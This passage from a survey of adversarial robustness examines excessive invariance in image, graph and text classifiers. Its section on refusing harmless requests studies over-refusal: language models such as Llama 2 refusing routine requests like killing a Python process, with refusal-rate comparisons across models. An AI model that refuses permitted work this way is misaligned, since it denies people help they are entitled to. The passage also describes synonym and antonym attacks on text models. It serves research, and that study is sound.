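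The same problem may affect training. In one example, the weaker ten-step attack used during training turned a horse into something that people might take for a dog. The network would then have learned to call it a horse. The researchers didn't measure how many training images change in this way.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) also reports an anecdote in which a lecture audience saw two CIFAR-100 images, each altered by at most 8/255, and a short list of possible classes. The alterations had changed the network's answer from "house" to "road" for one image and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other, and most of the audience agreed with the new answers. Two selected images can't show how common such cases are.

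### Larger photographs and larger changes

The best evidence from people outside a research team comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They recruited 119 people online, showed them 224-by-224-pixel photographs for a fifth of a second each, and asked them to choose among nine animal classes.

Gaziv and colleagues altered the photographs with PGD, using either an ordinary ResNet-50 or one adversarially trained at an l-2 radius of 1, 3 or 10. They allowed changes up to an l-2 length of 30. People can still recognize the animal under random noise of this length, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

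Changes computed on the ordinary network barely affected people's answers. Changes computed on the network trained at a radius of 3 were far more effective, and when they had length 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the researchers aimed for a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target class within the same limit had almost no effect.

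The short viewing time doesn't seem to explain the results, because varying it from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference. But people had to pick one of the nine classes, so some of the 90% may come from images that no longer showed anything clear. The 60% is better evidence that people saw a different animal.

Gaziv and colleagues found that an l-2 ball of radius 30 around a photograph often contains images that people put in another class, even though random noise of that size looks harmless. A network that kept its answer throughout such a ball would be wrong about those images. However, the standard ImageNet radius allows changes only about a fifth as large. In the same study, people also needed changes about twice as large as a similar robust network did to be equally likely to change their answer. So the results at radius 30 don't show that the standard radius is too large.

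All the photographs in these studies came from attacks that tried to change a network's answer. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, instead altered CIFAR-10 images by at least a chosen l-2 length while keeping the network's answer the same. The network still gave every image its original label at every length tested. In a pilot with five people, human accuracy was 85% on unaltered images and 88% at length 2.5, but fell to 63% at length 5, 37% at length 8 and 8% at length 16.

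When the images were altered the most, people mostly answered "cannot tell". Most of these images therefore belong in the oracle's garbage class and don't count as invariance adversarial examples. The changes that confused people were many times larger than the usual l-2 radius of 0.5. An adversarially trained network and an ordinary one both kept their answers on all the most heavily altered images, so this kind of invariance doesn't depend on robust training.

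## Do robust networks see images more as people do?

When researchers altered MNIST digits so that people saw a different digit, robust networks agreed with people's new labels less often than ordinary networks did. Yet other experiments suggest that adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision. These experiments mostly examine what a network responds to, or use images far from any photograph, rather than testing how it classifies images within the perturbation radius.

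### Gradients that people can read

The gradient of the loss shows how much each pixel affects a network's output, and it can be displayed as a picture. Tsipras and colleagues found that this picture looks like noise for ordinary networks but follows edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones.

They then ran PGD with a much larger radius than the one used in training. With an ordinary network, the altered image looked like a noisy copy of the original, but with a robust network it often looked like an example of another class. Gradually blending the original into the altered image gave a plausible sequence from one class to the other. Such sequences had previously required generative models or specially designed methods.

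Tsipras and colleagues attribute this to the choice of perturbations. People ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them gains an invariance that people already have.

That explanation works only if the radius is small enough. On MNIST, they trained at an l-infinity radius of 0.3, and the human-label study found invariance errors at that radius. The two groups tested different networks, but the results suggest that readable gradients don't rule out such errors.

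### Images with matching representations

A network's representation of an image, $R(x)$, is the set of activations in its last internal layer, just before the logits. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, took two unrelated photographs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and altered the first until its representation was as close as possible to that of the second:

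$$\min_\delta\; \lVert R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the altered image still looked like $x_1$, even though its representation nearly matched that of $x_2$. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the altered image came to look like $x_2$, regardless of the starting photograph. The same happened when $x_2$ showed a class absent from training or a structured random pattern.

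The effect extended well beyond the training radius. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the size of $\delta$, they could match the ordinary network's representation with a small change, but they couldn't get close to matching the robust network's until the limit was many times the training radius. They also found that changing a photograph to increase a single number in its robust representation added a recognizable feature, such as stripes.

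These results seem to conflict with excessive invariance, because a network that ignored visible content should give different-looking images the same representation. But failing to find such images doesn't prove that none exist, and Engstrom and colleagues judged the similarity of the images by eye.

### Can people recognize a network's metamers?

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran a similar test with human participants. They started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced the same activations as a photograph at a chosen stage of a network. They kept an image only if the network also gave it the photograph's label, then asked people to assign each remaining image to one of 16 categories.

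People's accuracy at recognizing metamers fell to near chance at the latest stages of all ten ordinary vision networks tested, where many of the images looked like noise. Metamers from each of five adversarially trained networks were easier to recognize. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. But people still failed to recognize some late-stage metamers from every robust network, and they chose from only 16 options, which made even badly distorted images easier to guess.

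More robust networks did not reliably have more recognizable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognizability was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image network, were equally robust, yet people recognized one version's metamers much more often than the other's. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps for some reason other than robustness itself.

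Adversarial training can make a network more human-like in one way and not in another. The network learns to accept more of the images that people would put in the same class as a given photograph, but it may still accept images that people would put in a different class.

Other networks also tended to misclassify the metamers that people couldn't recognize, so the invariances that people don't share seem to be largely specific to each network.

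### Moving as far as possible from the original

Metamers stay as close as possible to the original photograph's activations at the chosen stage. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched in the opposite direction with a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze. It uses an image generator and an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best images found so far. The search has two goals:

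- Move the image as far as possible from the original at a chosen layer ("stretch").
- Keep the activity of one output unit, such as the one for "cup", close to its original value ("squeeze").

Stretching at the pixel level mostly changed brightness and contrast. Stretching at a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching at a late layer changed things like viewpoint or the number of objects. The pixel-stretched images were at an l-2 distance of about 281 from their originals, roughly twice the distance between two ImageNet photographs of the same class.

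Twenty-five people saw images from an ordinary ResNet-50 and from a robust one trained at an l-2 radius of 3. They saw each image for a twentieth of a second and chose among 12 classes. They recognized the robust network's images more often overall, but its advantage was smaller for images stretched at deeper layers.

Tausani and colleagues also tested other networks on the images. The table shows the average accuracy of six robust networks, whose results closely followed people's.

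| Layer used | Ordinary network, metamers | Ordinary network, stretched images | Robust network, metamers | Robust network, stretched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 98.9% | 22.4% | 98.9% | 93.6% |
| Middle | 88.3% | 25.6% | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| Late | 12.1% | 63.6% | 99.0% | 88.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, l-2 adversarial training "fails to increase the interpretability of high-level invariances". That claim is too strong for these results, because the robust network still clearly leads in the last row. However, six ordinary networks doing the same task scored 78% on the ordinary network's late-layer images and 72% on the robust network's.

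The decline with depth may also be specific to l-2 training. For a network trained at an l-infinity radius of 4/255, accuracy stayed high or rose with depth when other l-infinity-robust networks classified the images. Tausani and colleagues did not test those images on people.

The method has two weaknesses as a test of invariance. Keeping one output unit active doesn't guarantee that the network's classification stays the same, because another class could still score higher. The generator also tends to produce natural-looking images, so it may miss the noise-like ones that an ordinary network assigns to the same class.

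### Noise that a network confidently calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, wherever they lie. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class and define it by a probability above 0.9:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

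For CIFAR-10, $D$ is 3,072. To sample the set, they started from an image of uniform random noise and followed the gradient to raise the probability of class $c$, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They stopped once the probability passed 0.9, then started again from new noise.

They measured how many dimensions the samples spread across in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ along the samples' principal components:

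$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and it underestimates the dimension when the true value is high.

| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
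| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Samples from an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

Across 18 networks, dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although none was trained to reduce it. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio (a measure of dimension) above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. More robust networks again had lower ratios.

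Salvatore and colleagues argue that this high dimension causes adversarial examples. In their simplified model, the images in a class form an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions. The $D-d$ dimensions it lacks add $(D-d)/6$ to its average squared distance from a random image. In simulations, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. If the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, a photograph of a ship is probably close to it. Across the 18 real networks, sets with fewer dimensions lay further from random images, which fits the explanation, but the networks also differed in many other ways.

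Most samples looked like noise, even for fairly robust networks. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced nothing recognizable, and its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. One with 71% produced recognizable samples for horse, dog and deer. Their ratios were 140, 133 and 80, still around ten times that of photographs.

These figures describe the samples rather than the full set. Strictly speaking, the full set has 3,072 dimensions for every network, because a small enough change to any image in it leaves that image's probability above 0.9. The set of images that people would call a cat also has 3,072 dimensions, because people ignore tiny changes too.

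The starting noise also affects the result. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,060, so the ordinary network's figure mainly shows how little the noise has to change before the network classifies it as a cat. The comparison uses photographs from a dataset, so it leaves out drawings, noisy pictures and other images that people would also recognize.

The threshold may exaggerate how much the dimension falls in robust networks. These networks typically assign only 60% to 70% probability to CIFAR-10 photographs that they classify correctly, so most real photographs fall below the threshold and outside their sets.

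Still, the samples show that even very robust networks confidently assign object labels to images in which people see no objects. The oracle labels these images as garbage, so they don't count as invariance adversarial examples.

### Where robust networks disagree with people

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared final answers on images in which people do see objects, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used four ImageNet networks, all adversarially trained at an l-infinity radius of 4/255, and generated images that two of them classified differently.

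For each image, they chose two networks, $f$ and $g$, and two classes, such as lion for $f$ and race car for $g$. An evolutionary search then adjusted the inputs of an image generator to minimize

$$-\log f(\text{lion} \mid x) - \log g(\text{race car} \mid x)$$

This quantity is small only when each network is confident of its own class. There were 1,008 images, three for each combination of the six pairs of networks and the 56 ordered pairs of the eight classes. Sixty people recruited online each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence.

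On images designed to make it disagree with another network, each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the image's other viewers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks matched people no more often on images that all ten viewers put in the same class.

The design fixes the average score at 50%, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with any choice a person makes. Individual networks can still score higher or lower. In simulations where one network's preferences matched people's, that network scored about 86% to 88%. The informative result is that none of the four networks did much better than the others.

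The other comparisons give a more useful estimate of the general gap. On images designed to make two other networks disagree, the four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues then tested another 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the images. On average, these agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks did not agree with people significantly more often, but with only 17 networks, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected.

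These images were chosen because two robust networks classified them differently, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs. People also had to pick one of two classes, even if an image looked like neither.

The study included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether robust training improved or worsened agreement with people. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte that compared robust and ordinary networks on small images. When the two disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one. Robust training may therefore bring a network's judgments closer to people's but still leave them far from matching.

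### Inside the ball and outside it

Part of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate a network's representation of an image from the label it assigns. Engstrom and colleagues showed that different-looking images tend to have different representations in a robust network. But different representations can lead to the same label, so a robust network's representation could change when a digit changes, even if its label doesn't. None of these studies checked whether the robust MNIST networks' representations reflected the changes that their labels didn't.

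The studies also examine different parts of input space. Robust training directly constrains a network's outputs only inside the balls around training images, but evidence from metamers and noise suggests that it also improves behaviour outside them. A network can stop labelling most noise images as cats, yet become more likely to keep the label "cat" when a small change to a cat image makes it show a dog.

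Inside the ball, the effect depends on whether the radius exceeds the distance at which the correct label changes. Most of the evidence for closer agreement with people comes from ImageNet networks trained at small radii, whereas the clearest invariance errors come from MNIST networks trained at large ones. None of these studies measured both effects on the same networks as the training radius grew, so it isn't known whether a network trained on photographs would still have more recognizable metamers at a radius where it began to ignore changes that alter the correct label.

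## Does the conflict arise with other kinds of change and other kinds of data?

Most of the results so far concern image networks that have to withstand one kind of change, measured in one norm. But attackers can also rotate a picture or alter a few pixels a lot, and making a network more robust to one kind of change can make it less robust to another. Networks that classify graphs and text show similar conflicts, which are sometimes easier to study because a computer can work out when the right answer has changed.

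### One norm against another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, returned to the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and thousands of weak ones. They compared l-infinity attacks with attacks in the l-1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. With 10,000 weak features of mean 0.03, reversing each kind of feature takes a change of this size:

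| Features reversed | l-infinity size | l-1 size |
|---|---|---|
| The strong one (from 1 to −1) | 2 | 2 |
| All the weak ones (mean from 0.03 to −0.03) | 0.06 | 600 |

An attacker limited to changes of 0.06 in l-infinity can reverse only the weak features, while one limited to 2 in l-1 can reverse only the strong one. Tramèr and Boneh proved that a classifier's robust accuracies against these two attackers add up to at most 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer gets 50% against each attacker, so no classifier can have a higher average accuracy across the two.

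The reason is that the two attacks can produce identical inputs. If the weak features of an input labelled +1 are reversed, the strong feature still usually indicates +1, but the weak ones now indicate −1. Reversing the strong feature of an input labelled −1 produces exactly the same distribution, so whenever a classifier gets the first kind of input right, it gets the second kind wrong.

They proved a similar result for l-infinity changes and small rotations or shifts. If the features form a grid, shifting the image by up to 3 pixels horizontally and vertically can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions. A classifier that ignores all 49 positions is robust to these shifts, but it then has only the weak features, which an l-infinity attacker can reverse.

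On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used an l-infinity radius of 4/255 and an l-1 radius of about 7.8. Each column below gives accuracy when the attacker can choose between two kinds of change for each image. The last row gives the highest accuracy a single network could reach if it matched the best specialist for each kind.

| Training | l-infinity or l-1 | l-infinity or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
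| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The worse of the two changes for each image | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Limit set by the specialists | 66.2% | 71.0% |

Training against both kinds of change leaves a gap of about 5 points, far smaller than the theorem would lead us to expect. These networks had 100% accuracy on their training images, so the gap appears only on new ones. Training against l-infinity alone didn't make the network more vulnerable to rotations. Accuracy under the rotation attack was 5.9% for the ordinary network and at least 8.7% for the l-infinity network.

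The results on MNIST were worse. A network trained against l-1, l-2 and l-infinity attacks together was only 52% accurate under attacks that don't use gradients, partly because of the training method. The network learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which stops l-infinity attacks. An l-1 or l-2 attack can push a few pixels over the threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so the gradient-based attacks used in training rarely found such changes.

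A network that resists two kinds of change separately may still not resist a mixture of them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation with smaller l-infinity noise, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

### Rotations of any size

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) studied random rotations through any angle, instead of the worst-case small rotation, in *Can we have it all?* In their version of the artificial dataset, a rotation rearranges the weak features but leaves the strong one in place. An l-infinity attacker can make an unrotated input of one class look like a rotated input of the other, except for its strong feature. The bound of Tsipras and colleagues therefore also applies to accuracy on rotated inputs.

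This conflict is milder than the one Tramèr and Boneh found. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is equally accurate on rotated and attacked inputs, because neither change reverses that feature. The theorem only prevents a robust classifier from being much more accurate than this one on rotated inputs.

Kamath and colleagues also trained an older image network, VGG16, on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy on randomly rotated images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
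|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| Random rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, on rotated images | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Rotations first, then both in growing steps | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Adversarial training alone hardly changed accuracy on rotated images. But when one network was trained to be robust to both rotations and adversarial perturbations, standard accuracy fell much further than with training for either alone. Increasing the rotation range and the perturbation radius in steps recovered some of the loss. Training for one and then the other didn't work, because the second round removed the robustness gained in the first. For example, a network trained adversarially and then on rotated images had a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

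Kamath and colleagues also measured the share of images for which a network gives the same answer after the image is rotated, whether or not that answer is right. This share fell steadily as the adversarial training radius grew. Conversely, training on larger rotations moved the decision boundary closer to the test images.

Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, are built to respond similarly when an object moves, because they apply the same filters at every position. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) finds that weakening this shift invariance made networks more robust on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. On artificial data, shift invariance reduced robustness only when it effectively added dimensions to the training data.

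### Relying on the background

A spurious feature, such as the water behind a duck, predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with why the label is right. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) show in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that robust training can encourage models to use such features, though one might expect it to discourage their use.

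Their theory concerns linear prediction with weights $\theta$. The worst squared error within a radius $\varepsilon$ is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\langle\theta,x+\delta\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|y-\langle\theta,x\rangle| + \varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_*\big)^2$$

For an l-2 attack, $\lVert\theta\rVert_*$ is the Euclidean length of the weights. For an l-infinity attack, it is the sum of their absolute values.

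Suppose a core feature always equals the value to be predicted and a spurious feature nearly always does. If the predictor uses only the core feature, with a weight of 1, either attacker can shift the prediction by $\varepsilon$. If it gives each feature a weight of 0.5, the length of the weight vector falls to 0.71, and the l-2 attacker can shift the prediction by only $0.71\varepsilon$ because it has to spread its change over both features.

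The l-infinity attacker can change both features by the full $\varepsilon$, so splitting the weight between them gives no protection. But if the spurious feature is three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on that feature alone is enough, and the l-infinity attacker can shift the prediction by only $\varepsilon/3$. The theory therefore predicts that l-2 training increases reliance on spurious features, and that l-infinity training does so only when those features are large.

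Moayeri and colleagues tested how much 20 adversarially trained ResNets depend on image backgrounds. Ten were trained against l-2 attacks and ten against l-infinity attacks. On ImageNet-9, they compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Nine of the l-2 networks lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than ordinary networks did, but only five of the l-infinity networks did. The largest relative loss they highlight was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network of the same design. On Waterbirds, the corresponding counts were all ten l-2 networks and six l-infinity networks.

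The evidence for l-2 training is strong. For l-infinity training, which is more common, about half of the networks did worse than ordinary ones, which could easily happen without any consistent effect. However, the losses tended to grow with the radius.

Lower standard accuracy doesn't seem to explain the results. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise and blur to photographs without changing their backgrounds, adversarially trained networks kept about the same share of their standard accuracy as ordinary networks did. On ObjectNet, where people photographed household objects in unusual positions and places, they kept a smaller share than ordinary networks did.

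Moayeri and colleagues also tinted CIFAR-10 images so that the colour usually indicated which half of the classes an image belonged to. When the tint was more reliable, networks were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images were tinted in the same way. On such a test set, a network would get higher robust accuracy by using the wrong feature.

### Graphs with a known right answer

Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. Robustness requirements usually allow an attacker to add or remove a certain number of links, which corresponds to the l-0 norm. But nobody can tell by looking at a large graph whether those changes should have altered a node's label.

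*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by generating graphs from known probabilities. Each graph has 1,000 nodes, divided into two classes. The chance of a link is 0.63% between two nodes of the same class and 0.15% between two nodes of different classes, so a typical node has about three neighbours from its own class and one from the other. Each node also has numerical features whose averages differ between the classes.

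Because the probabilities are known, a formula gives the most likely class of any node, even after an attack, and Gosch and colleagues use it as the oracle. If a node's features carry no information about its class and it has three neighbours in class A and one in class B, adding three links to class B makes B the more likely class. A network that still predicts A is over-robust, which is their term for excessive invariance. If the formula still gives A but the network switches to B, the change is an ordinary adversarial example.

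Small attacks often changed the right answer. When the class averages were one standard deviation apart, adding one link changed the most likely class of 9.1% of the test nodes, and adding three changed it for 46.8%. When an attack could add as many links as the node already had, plus two, the figure was 99.4%. A network robust to attacks of that size would be wrong about nearly every node under attack.

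Gosch and colleagues then calculated how much of each network's measured robustness was over-robustness. If a network withstands ten link changes on average, but the most likely class stays the same for only seven of them, the over-robust share is 30%. They found a similar share, 30.3%, for a standard graph network with less informative features. The share was 11.4% under a stronger attack, which fooled the network after fewer changes.

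A network that ignores links gets a perfect score on the usual test, because no change to the links can affect its answers. In the same setting, however, the best classifier that does not use links is only 59.0% accurate, compared with 90.3% for the best one that does.

Adding label propagation, which passes the known labels of training nodes along the links, reduced the over-robust share from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy. It also often made the networks more robust to real adversarial examples. Ordinary graph networks receive the features of neighbouring nodes but not their labels, so they lack some of the evidence the formula uses.

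Gosch and colleagues also prove that accuracy and robustness don't conflict when they classify a newly added node. This follows almost directly from their definitions. The most accurate classifier is the formula itself, so it always agrees with the oracle and can't make either kind of error. The result doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who still count the original label as correct after their attack makes the other class more likely. Under Gosch and colleagues' definition, the correct label would change to the other class.

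Real graphs have no such formula for the correct class. On Cora-ML, a citation network, half of the nodes with a single neighbour kept their predicted class through more than ten link changes. This robustness looks excessive, but Gosch and colleagues can only conjecture that the correct class had changed.

### Synonyms and antonyms

In text, replacing a word with a synonym usually preserves the meaning, while replacing it with an antonym often reverses it. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, used this to test automatically for both kinds of error. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions ask the same thing. The synonym attack could replace any number of words, but the antonym attack could replace only one.

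For example, an ordinarily trained network correctly classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. When "difference" became "sameness" in one of them, the network still classified them as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded on the first task. BERT and RoBERTa are older language networks. SAFER, the synonym training method, swaps in random synonyms at every step.

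| Network and training | Standard accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, synonym training | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, adversarial training | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT, balanced training | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, synonym training | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
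| RoBERTa, adversarial training | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa, balanced training | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

Synonym training made both networks much less sensitive to synonyms but more likely to miss a reversal of meaning. BERT's standard accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

Chen and colleagues found clear evidence that synonym training made networks more vulnerable to antonyms. They describe adversarial training as having the same effect, but in their figures it left the antonym rate within 2 points of ordinary training in three of the four comparisons across the two tasks, and lowered it by about 9 points in the fourth. When they added or removed "not" instead of using antonyms, synonym training made networks worse on the question task but had no significant effect on the other.

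The absolute antonym rates are probably too high, because nobody checked that each swap changed the right answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", where changing "great" to "bad" doesn't alter whether the sentence implies an outdoor activity.

Balanced training teaches the network to represent a sentence similarly to its synonym version and differently from its antonym version. It reduced both kinds of error compared with ordinary training, although synonym training still gave the best protection against synonym swaps. At least for these word swaps, a network can make fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other.

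### Refusing harmless requests

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but the models also refuse some harmless ones that look similar. When asked the routine programming question "How do I kill a Python process?", Llama 2 replied that it could not assist in harming any living being. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes this over-refusal as a side effect of training a model to reject harmful requests more often.

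*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces refusals of harmless requests to harmless wording in the harmful requests used for training. Models still refused the phrases that remained when the researchers removed the harmful part. They refused reworded versions less often the more the wording differed from the original request. These phrases resemble overly robust features because they predict refusal in the training data and remain after a change that makes refusal wrong.

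Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 models with publicly available weights. These are results for four of the smaller ones on a single benchmark:

| Model | Refused harmless requests | Gave harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

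Across all 21 models, the two error rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Qwen did well on both and Airavata badly on both, so refusing more requests doesn't by itself make a model safer. But the models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show what happens when developers make one model stricter.

Comparisons of training methods address that question more directly. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that one existing method, R2D, made models refuse most harmful requests but often made them refuse substantially more harmless ones too. Another, SafeChain, reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones.

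As with unlimited changes to images, the same refusal of a harmless request can count as excessive invariance or as a sensitivity error, depending on which request we compare it with. If we start from a harmful request and change a few words to make it harmless, the model should switch from refusing to helping, so a model that still refuses is excessively invariant. But if a model answers "How do I stop a Python process?" and refuses when "stop" becomes "kill", it has made a sensitivity error, because it should have helped both times.

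A fixed radius would at least limit which requests to compare, but text has no agreed norm for measuring the distance between them. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) instead compared paraphrases that a separate language network rated as sufficiently similar, and found that models accept one wording of a request and refuse a close paraphrase. However, a similarity score can't guarantee that two requests have the same intent, and the researchers deliberately chose requests that automatic safety filters rated as borderline.

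The oracle's labels are also less certain here than for digits or animals. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.99 for how often each tested model refused harmless requests, but only 0.36 for how often it gave harmful answers. The judges disagreed mainly about partial help and answers with disclaimers.

The training goal doesn't require a model to respond the same way to every request within some distance of a harmful one. Developers can include nearby requests that need different responses in the training data, as balanced training does with antonyms. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained models on pairs of requests about the same event or institution, one asking for an explanation and the other for advocacy of something harmful. False refusals of the requests for explanation fell sharply, while refusals of the harmful requests stayed high.

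## How should a robustness requirement be chosen and tested?

A robustness requirement is safe to train on only if a correct classifier could meet it, and researchers can check this before they train anything. Suppose a classifier agreed with the oracle on every input that people can label. Its answer would have to change wherever the right label changes, so its robust accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ could be no higher than the share of inputs whose label-changing distance exceeds the radius:

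$$\Pr\big[\varepsilon^*(x) > \varepsilon\big]$$

People relabelled 26% of the handmade MNIST digits at a radius of 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. Judging by these digits, a classifier whose labels always matched people's would have a robust accuracy of at most about 74% at 0.3 and 12% at 0.4. A network that scores far above these rough limits must be insensitive to changes that people notice.

### Estimating the label-changing distance

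The obvious way to set a radius is to take random test images, have someone search for small changes that turn each into another class, and ask other people to label the results. The radius should be small enough that almost none of the attempts within it change the label people give.

Such a search can only show that a radius is too large. If nobody changes any of 50 random images, up to about 6% of all images might still be changeable (at 95% confidence). A better search might also find changes that this one missed. A person with an image editor found many that the automated search of Tramèr and colleagues had missed. It therefore makes sense to choose a radius well below the smallest one at which labels are known to change.

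Photographs are hard to edit by hand within an l-infinity limit. Tramèr and colleagues suggest generating the candidates with a slightly robust network, since large perturbations computed on such a network often look like another class. They note that this already works on CIFAR-10 at 32/255, a radius that two published defences target for robustness. They also cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain, another ImageNet class.

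### How much room does the radius need?

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, showed when the usual robustness requirement does not reduce accuracy. Their margin condition holds if some most accurate classifier keeps the same prediction within $\varepsilon$ of every input, except for a set of inputs with probability zero. Under this condition, minimizing a weighted sum of standard error and the extra error under attack still gives a most accurate classifier. If the condition fails, a large enough weight on the extra error gives a less accurate one.

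Their example has two squares with side length 2, centred at $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$. Inputs are spread evenly over both. The label is $+1$ with probability 0.7 in the right square and 0.3 in the left one, so the best rule predicts the sign of the first coordinate and has a standard error of 30%. Every point in the squares is at least 1 away from this rule's boundary, so robust training is harmless up to an l-infinity radius of 1.

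At a radius of 2, an attacker can push half of the inputs across the boundary. The best rule then fails on all of these and on 30% of the rest, which gives a robust error of 65%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%, so the requirement now favours a useless classifier over the best rule.

Suggala and colleagues cited an earlier study with human participants as evidence that CIFAR-10 violates the margin condition at l-infinity radii above 0.1, about three times the usual radius. They considered it an open question whether CIFAR-10 also violates the condition at the usual radii.

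Real data may never satisfy the condition exactly. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) replaces it with a margin rate $\Phi(r)$, the probability that an input lies within $r$ of a point where the most accurate classifier gives a different answer. If $\Phi(r)$ is at most 1%, the most robust classifier at radius $r$ has an error rate on unperturbed inputs within 1 percentage point of the best possible. If each input also has only one possible label, the most robust and most accurate classifiers disagree on at most 1% of inputs.

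The guarantee can fail abruptly. Chowdhury and Urner construct a distribution with clearly separated classes on which the two classifiers disagree on half of all inputs whenever the radius exceeds the permitted range, even slightly.

### A different radius for each input

A single radius must be small enough for the inputs closest to another class, which may leave other inputs with less protection than they could have. Chowdhury and Urner give an example with four points. Two of them, at $(-1, 0.9)$ and $(-1, 1.1)$, have different labels and are 0.2 apart, so a common radius cannot exceed 0.1. The other two, at $(1, 0.9)$ and $(1, 2)$, are 1.1 apart and could each have a radius of 0.55.

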